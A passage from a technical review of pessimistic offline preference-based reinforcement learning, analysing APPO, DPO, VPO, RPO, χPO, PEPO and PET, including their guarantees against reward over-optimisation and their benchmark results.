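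### Why APPO uses a different penalty

Setting $\beta=1/n$ penalises the average log-loss with a weight of one. Kang and Oh reject this penalty because, without a suitable multiplier, it does not guarantee that the policy improves efficiently with more data.

A small example shows what goes wrong. Two responses have true rewards of 1 and 0, so people prefer the better one 73 per cent of the time, and the reference policy picks each half the time. Suppose there are so many comparisons that $\hat r$ is exactly right. If the policy picks the better response with probability $p$, lowering the reward gap between the responses from 1 towards 0 reduces the policy's relative value by $p-0.5$ per unit. It also raises the average log-loss, but at a rate that grows from zero at the best fit to only 0.116 per unit when the gap is 0. Once $p$ exceeds about 0.62, the least favourable reward therefore ranks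 the worse response higher, and the next policy update moves probability back to that response. The alternating updates settle at $p\approx0.62$, which earns 0.38 less than always picking the better response, and more comparisons can't improve this.

APPO replaces the log-loss with an absolute difference. Let $\tau^0$ and $\tau^1$ be two trajectories drawn independently from the reference policy. The penalty for a reward $r$ is

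$$\mathcal E(r;\hat r)=\mathbb E_{\tau^0,\tau^1\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big|\big[r(\tau^0)-r(\tau^1)\big]-\big[\hat r(\tau^0)-\hat r(\tau^1)\big]\Big|.$$

Like the likelihood, it depends only on reward differences. It requires no human labels beyond those that produced $\hat r$, and APPO estimates it from a separate dataset of unlabelled trajectories. In each round, the algorithm looks for the reward that minimises

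$$V(\pi;r)+\lambda\,\mathcal E(r;\hat r).$$

Kang and Oh describe this as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds. Here the policy is chosen first, and the reward is then chosen to make that policy look as bad as the penalty allows.

The absolute value has a constant slope, even for tiny departures from $\hat r$. In the two-response example, half of all sampled pairs contain two different responses, so each unit of change in the gap adds $\lambda/2$ to the penalty but lowers the value of the policy that always picks the better response by only $1/2$. Any $\lambda$ above 1 therefore keeps the reward at $\hat r$, and the algorithm can find the best policy.

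The same property limits how pessimistic APPO is. Suppose no trajectory is more than $C$ times as likely under a policy as under the reference policy. Replacing $\hat r$ with $r$ can then lower the policy's value by at most $C\,\mathcal E(r;\hat r)$. If $\lambda$ is at least $C$, the penalty is at least as large as this reduction, so APPO scores the policy using $\hat r$ itself. Pessimism therefore affects only policies that make some trajectory more than $\lambda$ times as likely as it is under the reference policy.

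In the earlier three-response example, the language model gave $z_1$ and $z_2$ with probability 0.49 each and the overrated $z_3$ with probability 0.02. A policy that always gives $z_1$ has a largest ratio of $1/0.49\approx2.04$. With $\lambda=2.1$ and no restriction on the form of the reward, lowering the reward of $z_3$ becomes worthwhile once the policy gives $z_3$ more than about 10 per cent of the time, so APPO would hold it to roughly that rate and prevent most of the damage. But if $\lambda$ is 25 or more, the policy could give $z_3$ every time without any penalty.

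The number of comparisons does not appear in APPO's penalty, so additional comparisons improve $\hat r$ but do not change how far the reward may depart from it. APPO treats two kinds of trajectory the same if they are equally common in the unlabelled data, even if people have compared one of them much more often. FREEHAND's likelihood set, by contrast, rules out more rewards as people compare more responses, so FREEHAND becomes less pessimistic where the data are good.

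### Searching over value functions

Computing $V(\pi;r)$ for a new policy normally requires running that policy, which an offline learner cannot do. Kang and Oh avoid this with a change of variables. Let $Q_h(s,a)$ be the total reward expected from step $h$ onwards if the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then continues as usual. Let $Q_h(s,\pi)$ be its average over the policy's own actions in that state. For a task with $H$ steps, a standard identity called the performance difference lemma gives

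$$V(\pi;r)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[Q_h(s,\pi)-Q_h(s,a)\big].$$

All the states on the right-hand side come from the reference policy, so the dataset is enough to estimate the sum. The sum measures how much better the new policy's action would have been at each recorded state.

The value function also determines the reward. If the expected total from here is 5, and the expected total from the next state is 4, then this step must be worth 1. In general,

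$$r_h(s,a)=Q_h(s,a)-\mathbb E_{s'}\big[Q_{h+1}(s',\pi)\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Instead of searching for a reward and then computing its value function, APPO searches directly for a function $f$ to play the role of $Q$, and obtains the reward from this formula.

The full algorithm starts with a maximum-likelihood reward $\hat r$, a fitted model of the environment's transitions and a policy that picks actions uniformly. It then repeats two steps.

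1. Find the function $f^t$ that minimises the estimated relative value of the current policy $\pi^t$, plus $\lambda$ times the penalty.
2. Update the policy by $\pi^{t+1}(a\mid s)\propto\pi^t(a\mid s)\exp(\eta f^t(s,a))$, with a small step size $\eta$.

After $T$ rounds, the algorithm returns a mixture that picks one of the $T$ policies at random and follows it for the whole episode. In the two-response cycle, if every round uses the exact worst reward, the mixture's worst-case value is within 0.12 of the best possible value after 100 rounds and within 0.012 after 10,000, by the standard analysis of this update.

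The change of variables adds the assumption that the class of functions APPO searches contains the value function of every policy under every reward in the reward class. This is stronger than FREEHAND's assumption that the reward class contains the true reward. APPO's search may also include rewards that the original reward network cannot represent, which can make the worst case worse.

### The guarantee and the unknown constant

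Kang and Oh's main theorem assumes that total rewards lie between 0 and $R$, and that no trajectory is more than $C_{\mathrm{TR}}$ times as likely under the optimal policy $\pi^*$ as under the reference policy. The penalty weight must exceed $C_{\mathrm{TR}}$ while staying within a constant factor of it. With $M$ comparisons, $N$ unlabelled pairs of trajectories and a finite set $\mathcal A$ of actions, the returned policy then falls short of the optimal one by at most a constant times

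$$C_{\mathrm{TR}}\,\kappa\sqrt{H L_{\mathcal R}/M}\;+\;RH\sqrt{\max\{HT L_{\mathcal F},\,L_{\mathcal P}\}/N}\;+\;RH\sqrt{\log|\mathcal A|/T}.$$

Here $L_{\mathcal R}$, $L_{\mathcal F}$ and $L_{\mathcal P}$ are the logarithms of the sizes of the classes of per-step rewards $\mathcal R$, value functions $\mathcal F$ and transition models $\mathcal P$. Each logarithm includes a small correction that depends on the failure probability $\delta$ and, for $\mathcal F$ and $\mathcal P$, on $H$. For infinite classes, covering numbers replace the sizes. The constant $\kappa$ is the same as in FREEHAND's bound.

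The proof is worth following, because it achieves pessimism without a confidence set. Write $r^t$ for the reward that $f^t$ defines, and leave out sampling errors in the unlabelled data. Coverage of the optimal policy gives

$$V(\pi^*;\hat r)\;\le\;V(\pi^*;r^t)+\lambda\,\mathcal E(r^t;\hat r).$$

Since $r^t$ minimises the penalised objective for $\pi^t$, the true reward can't do better:

$$V(\pi^t;r^t)+\lambda\,\mathcal E(r^t;\hat r)\;\le\;V(\pi^t;r^*)+\lambda\,\mathcal E(r^*;\hat r).$$

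Combining these inequalities removes $\mathcal E(r^t;\hat r)$ and leaves

$$V(\pi^*;r^*)-V(\pi^t;r^*)\;\le\;\underbrace{V(\pi^*;r^*)-V(\pi^*;\hat r)}_{\text{error of the estimate}}+\lambda\,\mathcal E(r^*;\hat r)+\underbrace{V(\pi^*;r^t)-V(\pi^t;r^t)}_{\text{gain still available}}.$$

With enough comparisons, $\hat r$ is close to the true reward on pairs from the reference policy, so the estimation error and the penalty on $r^*$ are both small. The gain still available can be large in any single round, but the policy update keeps its average over all rounds small. The overestimate for the chosen policy, which Xiong and colleagues find hard to control, no longer appears.

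The dependence on the data also affects how many unlabelled trajectories are needed. Each policy depends on the value functions of all earlier rounds, so the proof has to cover up to $|\mathcal F|^T$ possible policies at each step. This multiplies $L_{\mathcal F}$ by $T$ in the bound. Halving the tolerated loss therefore takes 4 times as many comparisons and 4 times as many rounds, but up to 16 times as many unlabelled trajectories. FREEHAND's version for unknown transitions needs only 4 times as many. Kang and Oh present APPO's larger requirement as the trade-off for avoiding FREEHAND's nested search.

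The APPO paper also states that the number of comparisons matches FREEHAND's requirement. However, the number APPO needs grows with the square of the trajectory ratio, $C_{\mathrm{TR}}^2$, whereas FREEHAND's grows at most in proportion to $C_{\mathrm{TR}}$. With a ratio of 10, APPO's bound requires ten times as many comparisons.

A developer can't compute $C_{\mathrm{TR}}$, because it depends on the unknown optimal policy. If $\lambda$ is too small, the theorem no longer covers the optimal policy. The proof still works for any competitor whose largest ratio is below $\lambda$, so a small $\lambda$ in effect limits the comparison to policies near the data. If $\lambda$ is too large, the bound grows in proportion to it and the algorithm is no longer pessimistic, as in the example with $z_3$.

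The required weight can be very large for long tasks, since the trajectory ratio was about 14,000 in the earlier 100-step example. A weight that large satisfies the theorem's condition but hardly restrains a policy that favours rare trajectories.

The theorem also assumes that APPO finds the exact minimiser $f^t$ in every round. Kang and Oh call the algorithm computationally efficient because it replaces a constrained, nested problem with two standard kinds of network training. They acknowledge that the search for $f^t$ is generally non-convex. Gradient descent may work well on it, but the theorem doesn't cover cases where it fails to find the exact minimiser.

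### The Meta-World experiments

Kang and Oh tested a practical version of APPO on eight tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm presses buttons, opens drawers and moves objects. The data came from the training histories of agents that succeeded about half the time. Each dataset contained 100,000 to 800,000 recorded steps, plus 500 or 1,000 labelled pairs of 25-step segments. The researchers trained every configuration with five random seeds and measured how often the final policies completed the task.

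The strongest baseline fits a Markovian reward, which depends only on the current state and action, and then trains a policy with implicit Q-learning. Implicit Q-learning is an offline method that avoids relying on value estimates for actions absent from the data. APPO uses the same reward model. The table gives success rates in per cent, along with those of implicit Q-learning trained on the true reward.

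| Task | True reward | Baseline, 500 labels | APPO, 500 labels | Baseline, 1,000 labels | APPO, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button press | 88 | 10 | 54 | 8 | 59 |
| Button press behind a wall | 56 | 0.3 | 64 | 0.5 | 63 |
| Dial turn | 75 | 61 | 81 | 69 | 81 |
| Box close | 93 | 29 | 18 | 27 | 34 |
| Drawer open | 100 | 98 | 88 | 98 | 99 |
| Lever pull | 98 | 79 | 76 | 89 | 77 |
| Sweep into | 79 | 28 | 24 | 26 | 18 |
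| Sweep | 98 | 87 | 27 | 88 | 17 |

Among the five methods that learned from preferences, APPO had the best average rank, 2.125 against 2.316 for the Markovian-reward baseline. The lead is narrow, at three places in total over 16 settings, and each of the two methods beat the other in eight.

APPO's average success rate was also higher, at 55 per cent compared with 50, but all of that advantage came from the two button tasks. On the other six tasks, the baseline averaged 65 per cent and APPO 53. The differences on individual tasks are much larger than the difference in rank suggests. With 500 labels, APPO succeeded 64 per cent of the time on the button behind a wall, where the baseline almost never succeeded, but only 27 per cent on the sweep task, where the baseline reached 87. Doubling the labels did not help APPO on the sweep task.

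Kang and Oh chose their datasets well. Offline algorithms can sometimes perform well even with random or constant rewards, because they are conservative and stay close to competent behaviour in the data. This doesn't happen on the datasets used here, so a successful policy must have learned something from the preferences.

A further comparison used two tasks with more varied data, a mix of expert, random and partly random behaviour. On dial turn, APPO succeeded 32 per cent of the time with 500 labels and 39 per cent with 1,000, compared with 16 and 26 per cent for the baseline. The size of this advantage is quite uncertain, because there were five seeds and the standard deviations across them were between 13 and 19 points.

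### How much the results support the theory

The practical version leaves out or changes several parts of the algorithm that the theorem describes.

| | Analysed algorithm | Implemented version |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | A finite set | Continuous |
| Next state | Expectation under a fitted model | The next state recorded in the data |
| Value function | Exact minimiser in every round | Two networks trained by gradient steps, with the lower estimate used in the training target |
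| Policy update | Exponential reweighting | Gradient steps with a bonus for randomness |
| Final policy | Random choice among all rounds | The current network |
| Labels | Noisy choices between whole trajectories | Noise-free labels for 25-step segments, with ties |

Continuous actions are enough to put the experiments outside the theorem, because they make $\log|\mathcal A|$ infinite. $C_{\mathrm{TR}}$ can also be infinite if the optimal policy is deterministic while the recorded actions vary continuously. The final policy is no longer averaged over rounds, so it lacks the analysed algorithm's protection against cycling. Taking the lower of two value estimates adds a separate source of pessimism that the theorem does not include.

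The bound would be uninformative even without these differences. The reward model is an ensemble of three networks, each with three hidden layers of 128 units. Each network has about 33,000 weights between its hidden layers alone, while the main experiments use at most 1,000 comparisons. If the logarithm of the class size is anywhere near the number of weights, the first term of the bound exceeds the largest possible loss.

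The labels were also easier to learn from than human judgements, because real annotators make inconsistent choices. A program compared the true total rewards of the two segments and declared a winner if they differed by more than 12.5, and a tie otherwise.

In the experiments, $\lambda$ multiplies the relative value instead of the penalty and is set to 0.03, which corresponds to a penalty weight of about 33 in the original form. Kang and Oh found that APPO learned successfully over a wide range of settings, but tuning improved its performance and stability. The theorem doesn't provide a way to choose $\lambda$ from the data. If a developer chooses it by running the candidate policies and counting successes, the method is no longer strictly offline, and the result is only weak evidence about whether the weight exceeds the coverage constant.

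It is also hard to attribute APPO's successes to caution about the reward. On the dial task and the button behind a wall, APPO had higher average success than implicit Q-learning trained on the true reward, although the gaps are small relative to the variation between seeds. It did so even with only 100 comparisons in a test with fewer labels. A learner with the true reward has no reward errors to guard against, so at least part of the difference probably comes from how the two algorithms learn a policy. The sweep task also suggests that this difference matters, because APPO failed on most attempts even though the learned reward was good enough for the baseline to succeed 87 per cent of the time.

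Implicit Q-learning is itself conservative about unfamiliar actions, so the experiments compare two conservative methods. A cleaner test would train the same policy learner on the same learned reward, with and without the adversarial term, and track the true and learned rewards during training. This would show whether the term delays over-optimisation, which success rates at the end of training cannot show.

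*In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* avoids the game between policy and reward by keeping the reward fixed while the policy trains, so the two cannot keep changing in response to each other. When a learned reward is wrong at some steps, a value-based learner may join pieces of different trajectories into a route that only appears to be good. To counter this, the method combines value learning with a sequence model that imitates whole trajectories with high returns in the dataset. But it does not search for a least favourable reward, so FREEHAND's guarantee does not apply to the trained policy.

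## Pessimism in language-model training, with and without a KL penalty

APPO alternates between two networks, and developers of language models have two ways to avoid this. Several methods add a KL penalty. The best policy for any reward then has a known formula, so one network can represent both the policy and the reward. PET drops the penalty and uses best-of-n sampling as the policy, so only the reward needs training. Proponents of the two approaches disagree about whether training should keep a language model close to its starting point.

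### Writing the reward as a log-ratio

Let $\pi_0$ be the starting policy and $\eta$ the weight of the KL penalty. The policy that maximises $J(\pi;r)-\eta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$ is the reweighted starting policy from the first section,

$$\pi_r(a\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(a\mid x)\exp\big(r(x,a)/\eta\big)}{Z_r(x)},$$

where $Z_r(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

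$$r(x,a)=\eta\log\frac{\pi_r(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}+\eta\log Z_r(x).$$

A response therefore has a high implied reward if training has made it more likely than it was at the start. The term $\eta\log Z_r(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in comparisons. If $a^w$ is the preferred response and $a^l$ the rejected one, the log-likelihood becomes a function of the policy alone:

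$$\ell_{\mathcal D}(\pi)=\sum_{\mathcal D}\log\sigma\!\left(\eta\log\frac{\pi(a^w\mid x)}{\pi_0(a^w\mid x)}-\eta\log\frac{\pi(a^l\mid x)}{\pi_0(a^l\mid x)}\right).$$

This is the expression that direct preference optimisation (DPO) maximises.

DPO is not pessimistic. In the three-response example, the starting policy gives $z_1$ and $z_2$ with probability 0.49 each and the poor response $z_3$ with probability 0.02. Suppose people have compared only $z_1$ with $z_2$, and the estimated reward gap between them is 0.3. With $\eta=1$, DPO requires $z_1$ to be 1.35 times as likely as $z_2$. The probabilities $(0.563,\,0.417,\,0.02)$ and $(0.057,\,0.043,\,0.90)$ both satisfy this and fit the data equally well, although the second policy implies a reward for $z_3$ about 6 units higher than for $z_1$.

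### Pessimism becomes imitation

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, use the identity to turn pessimism about the reward into a simple addition to DPO. Their method, VPO, looks for a reward that fits the comparisons but under which even the best policy gains little. In the notation used so far, it minimises over $r$

$$\max_\pi\Big[J(\pi;r)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}};r)-\eta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\Big]-\beta\,\ell_{\mathcal D}(r).$$

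The maximising policy is $\pi_r$. Substituting the log-ratio for the reward shows that $J(\pi_r;r)-\eta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_r\|\pi_0)$ equals the average of $\eta\log Z_r(x)$ over prompts. The value of the reference policy contains the same average, plus $\eta$ times its expected log-ratio. The normalising constants cancel, and the bracket reduces to

$$-\eta\,\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_r(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\right].$$

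The training objective is therefore to choose the policy that minimises

$$-\beta\,\ell_{\mathcal D}(\pi)-\eta\,\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log\pi(a\mid x)\big].$$

The added term is an ordinary imitation loss, which decreases as the policy assigns more probability to responses from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If the reference is the starting policy $\pi_0$, the term equals $\eta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\|\pi)$ up to a constant, whereas the usual penalty uses the reverse direction, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_0)$.

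RPO, which Zhihan Liu and colleagues proposed in 2024, takes the preferred responses in the dataset as the reference. The term is then the usual supervised fine-tuning loss on those responses. Cen and colleagues treat RPO as the same idea with a different reference policy, which they call the calibration policy.

The choice of reference determines the probability of responses that have no comparisons. The derivative of the bracket with respect to the reward of a response $a$ is proportional to $\pi_r(a\mid x)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)$. If $a$ was never compared with another response, the log-likelihood does not depend on its reward, so the two probabilities must be equal at the minimum. In the example, VPO with $\pi_0$ as the reference keeps the probability of $z_3$ at exactly 2 per cent. RPO reduces it towards zero, because $z_3$ never appears among the preferred responses. Neither result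 depends on $\beta$, which only controls how far the policy follows the comparisons between $z_1$ and $z_2$.

Other DPO variants use similar terms without deriving them from a worst case. DPO-Positive adds a term to stop DPO from making the preferred answer less likely, which can happen if the rejected answer becomes even less likely. Iterative reasoning preference optimisation adds a log-likelihood term because it improves performance on reasoning tasks. IPO replaces the Bradley-Terry model with a different loss. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) note that trust regions, length normalisation and losses with a bounded minimiser can help in practice but have not been proven to protect against over-optimisation.

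### What the KL penalty does for the theory

VPO and RPO choose the reward before the policy, which reverses the order in the max-min problem. Under some conditions, the KL penalty makes both orders give the same policy, because the penalised objective is strongly concave in the policy and convex in the reward. Cen and colleagues prove that the reward and policy VPO finds form a saddle point, meaning that each is optimal given the other. In the earlier example with two responses, the reward $(0.5,\,0.5)$ made every policy optimal. With a KL penalty and a uniform starting policy, only the equal mixture is optimal, which is the correct answer.

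The proof needs a convex set of rewards, which linear rewards form but the rewards of a fixed-size network generally do not.

Cen and colleagues also bound VPO's loss for linear rewards. With $\beta=1/\sqrt n$, the bound falls as $1/\sqrt n$ if the data cover the relevant directions. But it includes the distance between the average features of the learned policy and those of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, measured in the inverse-covariance norm. The guarantee therefore depends on how well the data cover policies other than the competitor, as Barla and colleagues object. If the learned policy moves in a direction that none of the comparisons cover, this distance grows in proportion to $\sqrt n$. The bound contains the square of the distance divided by $\sqrt n$, so the bound gets worse as data accumulate.

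In their offline experiment, Cen's group trained Flan-T5-XL and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models on multiple-choice science questions from the ARC-Challenge benchmark. They paired the correct answer to each of 1,119 questions with every wrong one, which gave 3,357 comparisons. DPO's accuracy declined as training continued, while VPO's did not. This is evidence that the imitation term stabilises training, but the experiment is a limited test of caution about unfamiliar responses. Every answer option appears in a comparison, so the only unseen responses are those that don't pick an option.

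### The case for a chi-squared penalty

χPO, a method that Audrey Huang and colleagues proposed in 2024, rests on the argument that KL divergence is the wrong measure of distance. Suppose the comparisons come from $\pi_0$ and let $e(a)$ be the error of the learned reward. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb E_{\pi}|e| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb E_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}\right]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[e^2]}.$$

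The first factor measures how much larger the error can be under the new policy than it typically is on the data. The expectation inside it is one plus the chi-squared divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi_0$. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it grows far more slowly when a policy favours a rare response. The table covers a policy that always gives one response.

| Probability of that response under $\pi_0$ | KL divergence in nats | Chi-squared divergence | Possible error, as a multiple of the typical error |
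|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 0.02 | 3.9 | 49 | 7.1 |
| One in a million | 13.8 | about a million | 1,000 |

From the top row to the bottom, the KL divergence rises 20-fold, but the possible error rises about 700-fold. A KL weight large enough to offset the possible error on the rarest responses would heavily penalize changes to the common ones.

χPO adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. The implied reward changes from the log-ratio to

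$$r(x,a)=\eta\left[\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}+\log\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\right]+\text{a constant for each prompt},$$

and the rest of DPO stays the same. Suppose $\eta=0.1$ and the model overrates a response by 1. Ignoring changes in the constant, DPO makes that response about 22,000 times as likely as before, and χPO about 9 times.

The resulting guarantee depends on how well the data cover the competitor rather than every policy. According to Barla and colleagues, it also applies to non-convex policy classes, unlike RPO's. However, it assumes the comparisons come from the starting policy. The best version also requires the developer to set the penalty weight using the competitor's density ratio, which is unknown. Without it, the number of comparisons needed grows with the square of the ratio.

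### When the source of the responses is unknown

RPO's guarantee similarly requires a known policy that the data cover well. This is often unrealistic. For example, the UltraFeedback dataset contains responses from many models, including GPT-4, whose output probabilities outside developers cannot compute.

Barla and colleagues propose a method called PEPO that needs only the responses themselves. It splits the comparisons into $L$ separate parts and trains a DPO-style policy on each. By the log-ratio identity, each policy defines an estimate of the reward, and the lowest of these estimates defines a pessimistic reward. Translated back into a policy, this gives

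$$\pi_{\text{out}}(a\mid x)\;\propto\;\min_{\ell}\ \tilde\pi^{\ell}(a\mid x)\,e^{-\zeta^\ell(x)}.$$

The factor $\zeta^\ell(x)$ puts the estimates on a common scale by averaging each one over responses to the same prompt in the other parts of the data. Being pessimistic about the reward then amounts to requiring the policies to agree. If two policies give three responses the probabilities $(0.6,\,0.3,\,0.1)$ and $(0.5,\,0.1,\,0.4)$, and the scale factors are equal, the smaller probabilities for each response are $(0.5,\,0.1,\,0.1)$. Dividing by their sum of 0.7 gives about $(0.71,\,0.14,\,0.14)$, so a response that is likely under only one policy remains unlikely.

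Rejection sampling avoids the impossible task of summing over all possible texts. One policy proposes a response, and the algorithm accepts it with a probability equal to the minimum probability across the policies divided by the proposing policy's probability. In the example, it accepts 70 per cent of proposals. Sampling is slow when the policies disagree strongly, so for the large experiments the researchers apply the minimum token by token, which is faster but only approximates the analysed policy.

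PEPO's guarantee covers only finite sets of prompts and responses, and the number of comparisons it needs grows with the number of prompts times the square of the number of responses. For 1,000 prompts with 100 responses each and a 5 per cent failure probability, the theorem requires 67 policies, but the researchers use two or three for most models. The scale factor also relies on the same prompt recurring in different parts of the data, which is unusual in language datasets.

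On UltraFeedback, DPO's win rate against the initial model rose for a few epochs and then dropped, while PEPO's rose and levelled off. With each method at its best epoch, PEPO won 76.1 per cent of comparisons with the initial model for Llama and 87.2 per cent for Mistral. χPO won 70.7 and 82.8 per cent, and RPO won 69.7 and 72.4 per cent. The data did not come from the initial model, so the assumptions behind χPO and RPO failed. Barla's group report that the gap narrows in a synthetic problem where those assumptions hold.

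### PET lowers the reward against best-of-n sampling

PET, the method of Xu and colleagues, keeps a separate reward network and removes the KL penalty from the objective. It minimises over $r$

$$\max_{\pi}\big[J(\pi;r)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}};r)\big]-\beta\,\ell_{\mathcal D}(r),$$

but considers only best-of-n sampling from a fixed base policy, with any reward doing the ranking. Under this restriction the inner maximum is known. Whatever the $n$ samples are, no rule for choosing among them can achieve a higher reward under $r$ than ranking them by $r$ itself. The best policy for the current reward is therefore best-of-n sampling with that reward, and it requires no training.

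This leaves a minimisation over the reward network, which PET starts from an ordinary maximum-likelihood reward model. Each update works as follows.

1. For each prompt in a batch, draw $n$ responses from the base policy and keep the one with the highest current reward, $a^{\text{best}}$.
2. Draw one response $a^{\text{ref}}$ from the reference policy.
3. Take a gradient step that lowers $r(x,a^{\text{best}})-r(x,a^{\text{ref}})$ plus $\beta$ times the log-loss on the comparisons.

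PET holds $a^{\text{best}}$ fixed when computing the gradient, even though $a^{\text{best}}$ depends on the reward. A tiny change in the network's weights normally leaves the same response with the highest reward. That response changes only when two are tied for the highest reward, so the switch doesn't affect the maximum. The derivative of the highest reward is therefore the derivative of that response's reward, and PET doesn't need to calculate how the sampling policy would change.

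A simple example shows how strongly this pulls the reward down. Suppose two responses have true rewards of 1 and 0, the base and reference policies give each half the time, and there are enough comparisons to determine the gap exactly. With $n=64$ and a weight of $\beta=10$ on the average log-loss, the values used in the main experiments, PET reduces the gap from 1 to about 0.76 but preserves the ranking. If people preferred the better response at most 55 per cent of the time, however, the gap would shrink to zero, no matter how many comparisons there were.

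### The missing step in PET's guarantee

Xu and colleagues prove that best-of-n sampling with the PET reward $\hat r$ performs nearly as well as any other best-of-n policy that the data cover. The proof in their appendix follows RPO's. Let $\hat\pi$ be the best-of-n policy that ranks by $\hat r$. One step requires

$$V(\hat\pi;\hat r)-\beta\,\ell_{\mathcal D}(\hat r)\;\le\;V(\hat\pi;r^*)-\beta\,\ell_{\mathcal D}(r^*),$$

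which means that no reward, including the true one, gives $\hat\pi$ a lower penalised value than $\hat r$ does. PET's objective does not ensure this. It chooses the reward whose own best policy gains least, so it guarantees only

$$V(\hat\pi;\hat r)-\beta\,\ell_{\mathcal D}(\hat r)\;\le\;V(\pi^*_n;r^*)-\beta\,\ell_{\mathcal D}(r^*),$$

where $\pi^*_n$ is the best-of-n policy that ranks by the true reward. The right-hand side is larger here, because $\pi^*_n$ does at least as well as $\hat\pi$ under $r^*$. The proof therefore needs a saddle point, so the two orders of optimisation have to agree. In VPO the KL penalty provides one when the rewards form a convex set. PET removes the penalty and offers no substitute.

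With a convex set of rewards, the step would still be valid if the solution involved no ties between responses, but PET's objective tends to create them. In the three-response example, $z_3$ is overrated and absent from the comparisons, and we now use the original language model as both base and reference. A draw of 64 responses contains $z_3$ about 73 per cent of the time. As long as $z_3$ has the highest reward, best-of-64 picks it that often, so PET lowers its reward. Once its reward falls below that of $z_1$, best-of-64 almost always picks $z_1$, while the reference policy still produces $z_3$ 2 per cent of the time, so PET raises the reward of $z_3$ slightly. The minimum is therefore at an exact tie between $z_1$ and $z_3$.

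Best-of-n sampling would still rarely choose $z_3$, because it seldom appears among the samples. But a policy trained to maximise the PET reward without a KL penalty could give $z_3$ every time and score as highly as one that always gives $z_1$. The theorem does not cover policies trained this way, although they produce PET's most striking results.

The guarantee has quantitative problems too. If rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, the theorem sets the penalty weight to

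$$\beta=\frac{\sqrt n\,(1+e^R)^2}{2\sqrt{6\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}},$$

where $n$ is now the number of comparisons and $\mathcal N$ the covering number of the reward class. This formula suits the average log-loss, although the paper defines the loss as a sum. Take 100,000 comparisons, $R=1$ and a billion-parameter network, with one nat of $\log\mathcal N$ per parameter. The prescribed $\beta$ is then about 0.03. The bound on the loss, for a coverage coefficient of 1, is about 1,700, when no policy can lose more than 2.

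Xu and colleagues instead fix $\beta$ at 10, following earlier DPO experiments. Under the same assumptions, this value would be correct for a class with $\log(\mathcal N/\delta)$ of about 8,000. In the theorem, $\beta$ also grows with $\sqrt n$, so that pessimism fades as evidence accumulates, which does not happen with a constant $\beta$.

### PET's experiments

Xu's group used Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, for both the policies and the reward models. The main task was to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. A larger model, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, judged whether each summary was better than one written by a person. The supervised model from which training started won 25.6 per cent of these comparisons.

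The researchers first tried best-of-n sampling, using the same $n$ for PET and for the final policy.

| Number of samples | Win rate with ordinary reward (%) | Win rate with PET reward (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28.4 | 38.2 | 9.8 |
| 32 | 32.0 | 36.6 | 4.6 |
| 64 | 32.0 | 39.2 | 7.2 |
| 128 | 34.2 | 36.8 | 2.6 |

PET helped at every setting, but this is weak evidence that it prevented over-optimisation. The ordinary reward's win rate was still rising at 128 samples, so over-optimisation had not yet begun to lower it. If PET's advantage came from resisting over-optimisation, it should grow with $n$, but it was smallest at the largest $n$. PET may instead have improved the ranking of fairly ordinary responses, for example by training the reward network on text from the policy as well as on the comparisons.

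The researchers then trained policies with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The KL penalty, where they used it, had a weight of 0.05.

| Reward and penalty | Win rate (%) | KL divergence from the reference policy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, with KL penalty | 40.2 | 9.2 |
| Ordinary reward, no penalty | 7.2 | 192.6 |
| PET reward, with KL penalty | 36.0 | 11.6 |
| PET reward, no penalty | 40.8 | 114.0 |

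Without the penalty, the ordinary reward led to a nearly useless policy, while the PET reward prevented this failure and gave the best result in the table. PET's success is surprising because it had searched for overrated responses among only 64 samples, which corresponds to a divergence of about 3 nats by the usual formula, yet the policy moved 114 nats away. The policy's average density ratio, the quantity inside the square root in the chi-squared argument, is at least $e^{114}$, or about $10^{49}$, so a guarantee based on that ratio is useless here. The reward network must have generalised from the responses PET corrected to very different ones. It is unclear how often this would happen with other models and tasks.

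The researchers repeated the main comparison with a second random seed. They also tested the methods on IMDB, where the model continues a film review and the true reward is a classifier's estimate of positive sentiment. The table gives means and standard errors over the two seeds.

| Method | Summaries: win rate (%) | IMDB: positive sentiment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with KL penalty | 40.5 ± 0.3 | 92.0 ± 0.2 |
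| DPO | 37.5 ± 1.3 | 95.0 ± 0.0 |
| RPO | 33.6 ± 0.4 | 93.1 ± 0.4 |
| χPO | 38.2 ± 1.0 | 93.0 ± 0.2 |
| PET, then PPO without penalty | 41.4 ± 0.6 | 96.1 ± 2.2 |

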